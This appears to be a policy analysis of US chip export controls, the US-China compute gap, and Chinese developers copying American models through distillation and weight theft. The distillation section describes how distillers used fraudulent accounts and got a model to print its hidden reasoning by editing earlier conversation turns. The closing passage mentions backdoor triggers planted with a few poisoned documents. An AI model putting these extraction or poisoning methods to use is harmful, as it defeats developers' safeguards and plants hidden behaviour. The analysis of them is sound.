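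A separate provision targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a separate licence to use the new chips to serve a large Chinese customer from Malaysia.

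The government also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats may matter as much as the licensing, since Malaysian and Thai authorities can inspect buildings that BIS cannot easily enter.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the 12,000,000 threshold with about 760 H100s, or with about 330 B200s, which fit into five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer in most countries import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

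A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train a frontier model. A chip achieves perhaps 40% of its top speed during training, so the cluster would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common benchmark for a very large model, would take more than ten years.

A cluster of 760 H100s could train smaller models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its leading model of December 2024, on H800s, which compute about as fast as H100s. The cluster could do the same work in about five months. It could also fine-tune larger models or run them for customers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of 18 H100s. With as much memory again set aside for users' requests, the cluster could run about 20 copies.

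The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any foreign data centre that could train a frontier model for a Chinese company, along with many that could not. It leaves out universities and small companies that rent a few dozen chips. The threshold will cover more capable systems only if BIS does not change it. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so 12,000,000 TPP will do more in 2028 than it does now.

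### What exporters have to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which export law defines broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier that sells 5,000 chips to a new company with no other customers, and doesn't ask who will use them, can't rely on its ignorance. BIS also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

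An honest operator can still be deceived. Suppose a Thai data centre rents 2,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to Moonshot. The rule covers indirect access, so the arrangement needs a licence. But the operator may see only the reseller's name and encrypted traffic. If the reseller lies and its papers are convincing, Moonshot can use the chips while the operator does not legally know who is using them.

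Customers may also be able to split their orders. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each would provide about 11,000,000 TPP, just under the limit, and the company would have 7,000 chips. The threshold is a stronger barrier to pre-training than to running and refining a model. The chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, which is hard to do between distant sites, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". But separate copies of a model can answer users from separate sites with little loss. The parts of post-training in which a model produces many answers for grading also divide well. Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on the threshold and how capacity is added up, so these details may change.

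Another loophole is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs huge systems of this kind and also develops large AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator would have to monitor what its customer runs, or trust the customer's account, to decide whether the exemption applies.

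The rule has less force over chips already abroad. It requires licences to supply or transfer chips, but does not treat renting them out as an export in itself. An operator that refuses to apply for a licence risks losing future deliveries, a serious threat to a growing business but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

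It leaves out data centres on American soil. These account for about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to a report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that Rogelberg described. The centre estimated that ByteDance accounted for most of this and would be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 would be about 30 times the threshold for a data centre abroad. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than Chinese AI development.

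McGuire argues for renting chips to Chinese companies rather than selling them because Washington can shut off rented access at once. This argument is strongest for data centers on American soil. Rogelberg noted that Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries for that reason. But Washington gains little from being able to monitor access and cut it off unless it does so.

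### Enforcement and Congress

BIS has to enforce these rules with a small overseas staff. In 2023 CNAS analysts wrote that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The number may have risen since, but the new rule adds a lot of work: licences for five countries, monthly reports, and questions about the customers of data centres worldwide. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, expected smugglers to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as smuggling through Southeast Asia became harder.

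It is also unclear how firmly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports the rule, which its officials must interpret and grant licences under. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

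Congress could strengthen the controls through three bills. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so it could regulate chip rentals directly instead of through the supply of chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an earlier version stalled in the Senate, and a revised one had passed the House by May 2026 despite opposition from industry groups and foreign governments. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. It is aimed at licences like those for the H200 and would do little about smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. This would help BIS find servers that have been moved from the data centre named in the paperwork, but it would not reveal who was using them over the internet.

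Any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. The rule can disappear faster than a statute, because BIS can amend it after the comment period and a later administration can decline to enforce it, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule within four months.

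## Whether chip controls preserve the American lead

Chip controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, yet Chinese developers remain only months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks where AI chips have gone since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang also gives a sevenfold gap in computing power and puts the American lead at six to nine months.

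The controls can preserve the lead only if a shortage of chips makes Chinese models worse or slows Chinese research, and only while China cannot make enough good chips itself. There is strong evidence that China will be short of domestically made chips for several years, but it is less clear how much the shortage holds back its models.

### What a shortage of chips does to a developer

A developer needs enough chips to finish one long training run, and China probably has them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated what it took to pre-train Kimi K3. A common rule of thumb is

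operations = 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Moonshot has not said how much data it trained K3 on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, which puts the training run at somewhat over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest AI chips, could complete the run in about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 days depending on how often the machines failed. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five days.

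Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the account technically consistent, though the model performs well below the frontier. But DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Training a large model on weaker chips is therefore slower and riskier, but no longer impossible.

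The shortage probably does more damage to research. By Cunningham's estimate, the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a new model. Developers use the rest for testing designs and data, training small trial versions, and post-training. With fewer chips, they can test fewer ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of stricter controls, argues that clever methods cannot replace chips, because finding them takes a lot of compute. But scarcity also gives developers a reason to look for efficient designs, and K3 and LongCat both leave most of their weights idle at any moment. Chinese developers can also read about methods that others used their own compute to discover.

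Huawei's chips are more competitive at running models than at training them, because inference depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei lags less than in arithmetic. Cunningham estimated that one GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when running models and eight to ten when training them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been promised about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculated that these could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with the smaller V4 Flash. He put demand from DeepSeek's business customers and software developers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the Huawei chips could plausibly handle most of it.

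Chinese companies would need many more chips to serve many more customers, and they also have less money to buy them than American companies do. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would probably have less compute than American ones.

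China's chip shortage matters less outside China, because others can supply the chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that data centres equipped with American chips also help Chinese models spread. Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, a cloud company in Brazil can sell access to it without using any of China's compute.

Compute could matter much more once AI models do most of the research on their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A company with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many AI researchers. CNAS (2025) expected this kind of advantage to reinforce itself, with more compute leading to better methods and better models. But progress may not be seven times as fast, since the AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

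Chinese executives say the shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes quoted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang). He saw no comparable shortage of talent or technology. DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round days after the remarks spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". A founder raising money has a reason to stress how much he needs, but these statements are more believable because they contradict the claim by Chinese officials and state media that the controls are futile.

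### Why a sevenfold gap is worth only months

AI improves so quickly that even a large shortfall in compute amounts to a fairly short delay. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best models, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year. If a country has 1/*k* of the leader's effective compute, it reaches the leader's current level after

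lag in years = log *k* / log *g*

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sevenfold gap amounts to a lead of about ten months, and doubling the gap to 14 times adds less than four months. The tenfold rate is only an illustration. At fivefold growth, the same sevenfold gap would amount to a lead of more than 14 months. But at any steady growth rate, doubling the gap adds a fixed amount of time to the lead rather than doubling it.

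The actual lag is shorter than ten months by most estimates, partly because Chinese developers also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models.

American companies also use much of their compute for things that comparisons of the best models don't measure, such as running models for far more paying customers than Chinese companies do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up in 2025, but that the United States would still benefit from its chips by using AI more widely across the economy. Chinese models did not catch up that year, but the United States can still benefit from its chips in this way.

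The spread of American compute across many companies does not explain why the lead is short today. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. On these figures, OpenAI alone had at least five times as much compute as DeepSeek. China could catch up somewhat by pooling its chips in one national project.

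### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's total output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

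This agrees with an older estimate, which Anthropic cited in May, that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI's newer work, most of Huawei's output depends either on memory that China cannot yet make in large quantities or on a slower substitute.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by Anthropic | 2026 | 4% |
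| Cited by Anthropic | 2027 | 2% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | Just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 2026 | About 0.5% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 2028 | About 1% |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which limits their uses.

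The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to process 100,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Smuggled HBM could add to that supply, but Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

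As the memory shortage eases, chipmaking tools will become the bigger problem for China's chipmakers. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and slows production. It fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI expects China to develop its own advanced machines only after 2030, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

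Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's links 72, and Huawei plans to ship one with 8,192 this year. However, the connections between distant chips in a system that large can become congested. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

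Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, but China holds about a seventh as much as the United States. Other Chinese chip companies account for some of the difference, and American chips account for much of it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If the United States could stop this supply, China would lose a large part of its compute, at least for a few years.

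### Two paths to 2030

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group modelled how the compute gap would change under two American policies. It defines the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

On the transactional path, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then shrinks. On the strict path, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on smuggling and renting, and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The gap doubles from 6x to 12x in 2027. By 2030 the outcome on either path depends on how well China's chip industry does:

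| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in all four cases. China then has 20 units on the transactional path and 6 on the strict path, or 33 and 20 if its chip production is strong. Strict enforcement reduces China's compute by about 14 units and strong chip production raises it by about 14, so a successful Chinese chip industry could cancel out the whole effect of strict enforcement.

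Chinese production matters most in the later years because new factories and memory lines take years to build, while a cut in foreign supply takes effect sooner. World chip output is also growing so fast that most of the chips that will be in use in 2030 have not been made yet. On the strict path, nearly all of China's new chips would have to come from its own factories, so its total would depend on their output.

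Epoch AI's projections suggest that weak production is more likely. Even with generous assumptions about memory, Epoch expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Rhodium's figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's because they cover all Chinese chip companies and include chips already installed. Still, Chinese firms seem unlikely to have a fifth as much compute as the United States by 2030 without American chips.

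Rhodium Group expects American policy to end up between the two paths, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. The evidence from late 2026 fits this forecast. After the November rule on renting, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues, but the H200 policy remained in place. Selling China three million H200s in one year would provide more compute than China could make for itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

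### Denial or dependence

Supporters of denial want to keep American chips away from Chinese developers while the United States still has a large lead in compute. Anthropic argues that the next few years matter most, because AI is starting to speed up AI research and an advantage now could grow into a lasting one. It thinks stricter chip controls and action against copying could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chris McGuire said in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese companies can copy only part of the training process, so the United States should make the rest as hard as possible by cutting off their access to American compute.

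Some people want to keep China dependent on American chips. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), they include Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has taken the same side. They see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, one that gives no one a decisive lead. They also argue that bans push China to build its own chip industry sooner, while sales earn money for American companies and give Washington something it can threaten to withhold.

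Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

The illustrative formula above suggests that Anthropic's target is ambitious. At tenfold annual growth, a 12x gap gives a lead of 13 months and a 17x gap about 15 months, assuming Chinese developers get no help from American models. A 24-month lead would require something more, such as AI research that speeds up progress in the United States but not in China.

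The best argument for keeping China dependent on American chips concerns software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is years behind. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find CANN's faults and help fix them, and Huawei will learn what new models need. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. Selling Nvidia chips to China would slow this process.

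But selling H200s to China would do little to slow Huawei's production in the near term. Huawei can't get enough memory to make all the chips it wants, so H200s would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei chips. Beijing is also trying to do without American chips, and it began its big chip programmes before the controls existed. If China keeps investing in its own industry whatever Washington sells, the sales would reduce the American lead without making China much more dependent on American chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that critics also worry American companies might end up financing their own replacements.

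Denying China advanced chips has drawbacks beyond lost sales. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars in disruption to chip companies and for China's retaliatory limits on rare earths and other minerals. It also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were about to build a decisive AI system with chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise have considered. That risk is speculative, but it grows with the belief that the leader in AI will win everything, which is also when the controls seem most attractive.

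### What would show who is right

The clearest test of denial will be how far Chinese models lag after their developers have worked under the new limits for about a year. If the lag grows well beyond nine months, and Chinese developers release fewer large models or ration access to them, the shortage is probably holding them back. The wide gap on Artificial Analysis's index in December 2026 can't be attributed to the renting rule, because developers had trained those models before it took effect. A simultaneous crackdown on copying would make the test's result harder to interpret.

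A leading Chinese model pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips would strengthen the case for keeping China dependent on American chips, since it would show that the bans had helped to create a working substitute. Cunningham says DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. An earlier sign would be the memory maker CXMT reaching 100,000 wafers a month before 2028 with few defective chips, which would make Rhodium's strong-production case more realistic.

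If Chinese companies buy H200s in large numbers and move work from Huawei's software back to Nvidia's, legal sales are making them dependent on Nvidia. The sales are not having that effect if Beijing discourages the purchases, or if companies use the H200s while continuing to adapt their models to Huawei's chips.

It is harder to tell whether AI research gives the leader a growing advantage. For that to happen, American companies would have to progress faster than Chinese developers using AI models of similar quality but with less compute. Speeding up alone would not be enough, because Chinese companies could speed up as well.

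## Copying American models through distillation and theft

Chinese developers partly make up for their chip shortage by training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Chip controls do not stop this directly, because a hosted model's answers travel over the internet as ordinary text. Stealing a model's weights would give a developer far more, but it is much harder.

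### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against that company's terms of use.

First the developer writes prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as fixing faulty code. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anyone might send that prompt once, but distillers send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts. They then collect the answers and throw out the bad ones, for instance by running each piece of code to see whether it works.

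Finally, the developer trains the student to reproduce the answers it kept, by minimising

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it. A token assigned a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 90% adds 0.1. Training changes the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely.

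A developer who can see the teacher's full output probabilities can use a richer objective:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

The second sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *pₜ(v)* is the probability the teacher gave it at that position. Suppose the teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The text would show the student only "Canberra", but with the probabilities it also learns that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer. Because each answer then teaches the student more, it needs fewer of them. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* points out that Chinese developers accused of distilling Claude had only the text.

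The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades can serve as rewards in post-training.

### What a student can and cannot learn

Distillation works well for copying the format of answers and methods that the teacher writes out step by step, but badly for knowledge the student lacks and tasks the prompts did not cover. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 study, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the results about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge showed that the models had mostly picked up its style. The researchers concluded that improving the base model would help more than collecting more answers.

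DeepSeek's work on its own models shows how much distillation can do when the base model is good. In January 2025 it trained existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, then solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition test. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved only 47%. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all of its reasoning. American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, which is why distillers put so much effort into extracting it.

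The number of alleged exchanges also suggests that distillation matters mainly in post-training. The largest reported campaign involved 151 million exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 35 trillion that Cunningham assumed for Kimi K3's pre-training. Yet 151 million is nearly 200 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. So a distiller still has to pay for pre-training, and needs more chips to train on the exchanges it collects.

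### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini model, but did not name the company behind it. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

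Anthropic later accused more companies and reported larger numbers. In June it told the Senate that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). In September it published new figures for Moonshot (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026) and Alibaba (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

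| Date of Anthropic's accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million in one operation |

The later figures may include exchanges already counted in the earlier ones, so adding them together could overstate the total. They also come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. But Anthropic gave specific details. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to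 a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

The White House also made the accusation on 23 April, in memorandum NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios. He wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks used to expose proprietary information, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memorandum named no company. Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is consistent with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 did worse on tests its developer had not reported.

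In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that accused six developers by name and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory contains a mistake that makes it less persuasive. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either model. Its list of Moonshot's sources also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies may have classified evidence for their main claim, but the published lists do not establish it.

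### How much of China's progress it explains

The day before the White House publicly accused Moonshot of copying, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from the company's own architecture and that K3 was not a distilled replica of existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* names two of the design changes, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Huang's denial does not rule out that Moonshot used some of Claude's answers in post-training. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed reported it. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state-owned *Global Times* in June.

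Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, became unavailable about three days later after the government's order, and returned on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected its answers for about three days in June and two weeks in July before announcing K3. That was too late to shape most of the pre-training, but there was time to use the answers in the last stage of post-training. After the White House accused Moonshot, one of the company's employees joked that it must have trained K3 in 15 days because Fable 5 "went public on July 1" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*), which leaves out the days in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes one distillation case that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, which also points to some copying of the company's newest models.

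According to 李, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, attacked K3's open release but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. His concession is somewhat more credible because he works for a competitor that has itself accused Moonshot of copying. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the whole industry uses distillation, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

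If Kimi K3 tells a user that it is Claude, that is only weak evidence of distillation. The public internet contains many conversations with Claude, and a model trained on them may sometimes call itself Claude. A user can also prompt a model to say it is Claude and then post only that answer. And a careful developer would delete Claude's name from the training data, so a model that never calls itself Claude may still have been distilled from it. Because K3's weights are public, researchers could run a better test by asking K3 who it is thousands of times in many languages, with no other instructions, and comparing its answers with those of models trained on similar web data. If K3 also shared Claude's unusual phrasings and rare errors, that would be much stronger evidence, but it still would not show whether Moonshot got the text through fake accounts or from a public collection.

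The best evidence of how much distillation matters is the trouble Chinese developers had this autumn, after American companies made it harder. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion weights, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the work blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin reported that Moonshot has also slowed down and has started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. These accounts come from unnamed people. If they are right, distillation saves Chinese developers some months on a large model, but they can still build one without it. Computing power may matter more, since Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses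 all its overseas chips.

### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so distillers buy access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of its other customers. Anthropic responded with stricter identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers abused most. These checks slow access for students, independent researchers and small companies, who may not have the documents a large firm can easily produce. They also don't stop distillers from obtaining answers second-hand. ClawBeat reported that some Chinese developers bought transcripts from resellers, and that some secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

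Companies also look for unusual patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers. Suppose that 25,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 9,750 honest users, so about three in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. Most of these would belong to people who send many similar requests for good reasons, such as researchers who test models.

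The three agencies recommended that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so the answers are less useful for training. Anthropic had already tried this with Fable 5, but apologised in June after researchers complained that hidden changes could spoil their experiments. It now redirects suspicious Fable 5 requests to an older model, and users can see when this happens.

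Hiding a model's reasoning denies distillers the most useful text. Claude's reasoning is sent encrypted to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so that Claude can continue. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest Claude models now reject a request if anything before the reasoning has changed. This rule applies to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

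Many legitimate programs edit earlier messages too, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers now have to rewrite the programs or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can raise costs by using many more tokens. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to check how a model reached its answer.

All these defences depend on American companies acting together, since a distiller can move to whichever company protects its models least. But competitors hesitate to share what they know about attackers because antitrust law may forbid it, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

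Sanctions would penalize the distillers themselves. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, publish their names and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. It would also let the president freeze their American assets. A House committee approved the bill in April, but *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

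Existing law offers no clear alternative. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that distillation may not violate federal laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. Experts quoted by Shen said that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. American developers are also in an awkward position when they call distillation theft, because they trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case (Fortune, 2026).

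Sanctions would also hurt some American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to the listed developers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using those models. The sanctions might also come too late to stop a copied ability from spreading. Once one Chinese developer publishes a model trained on Claude's answers, others can learn from that model without querying Claude themselves.

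### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, whereas distillation gives an imperfect copy of some abilities after months of work. The thief can run and alter the stolen model as freely as any open-weight model, and can use its full output probabilities for the richer form of distillation.

Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave the commission several reasons why China's motive to steal from American AI companies was growing. The best models had begun to offer a real advantage in hacking. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the market, so China could learn what the model could do only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which a foreign intelligence service could use directly.

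But Lohn thought China's incentives were mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services and wants its companies to depend on Chinese technology. It also worries about what foreign developers may have hidden in their models. Lohn cited research showing that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant a secret trigger. A spy agency that stole a model would have to consider that such a trigger might change how the model behaves.

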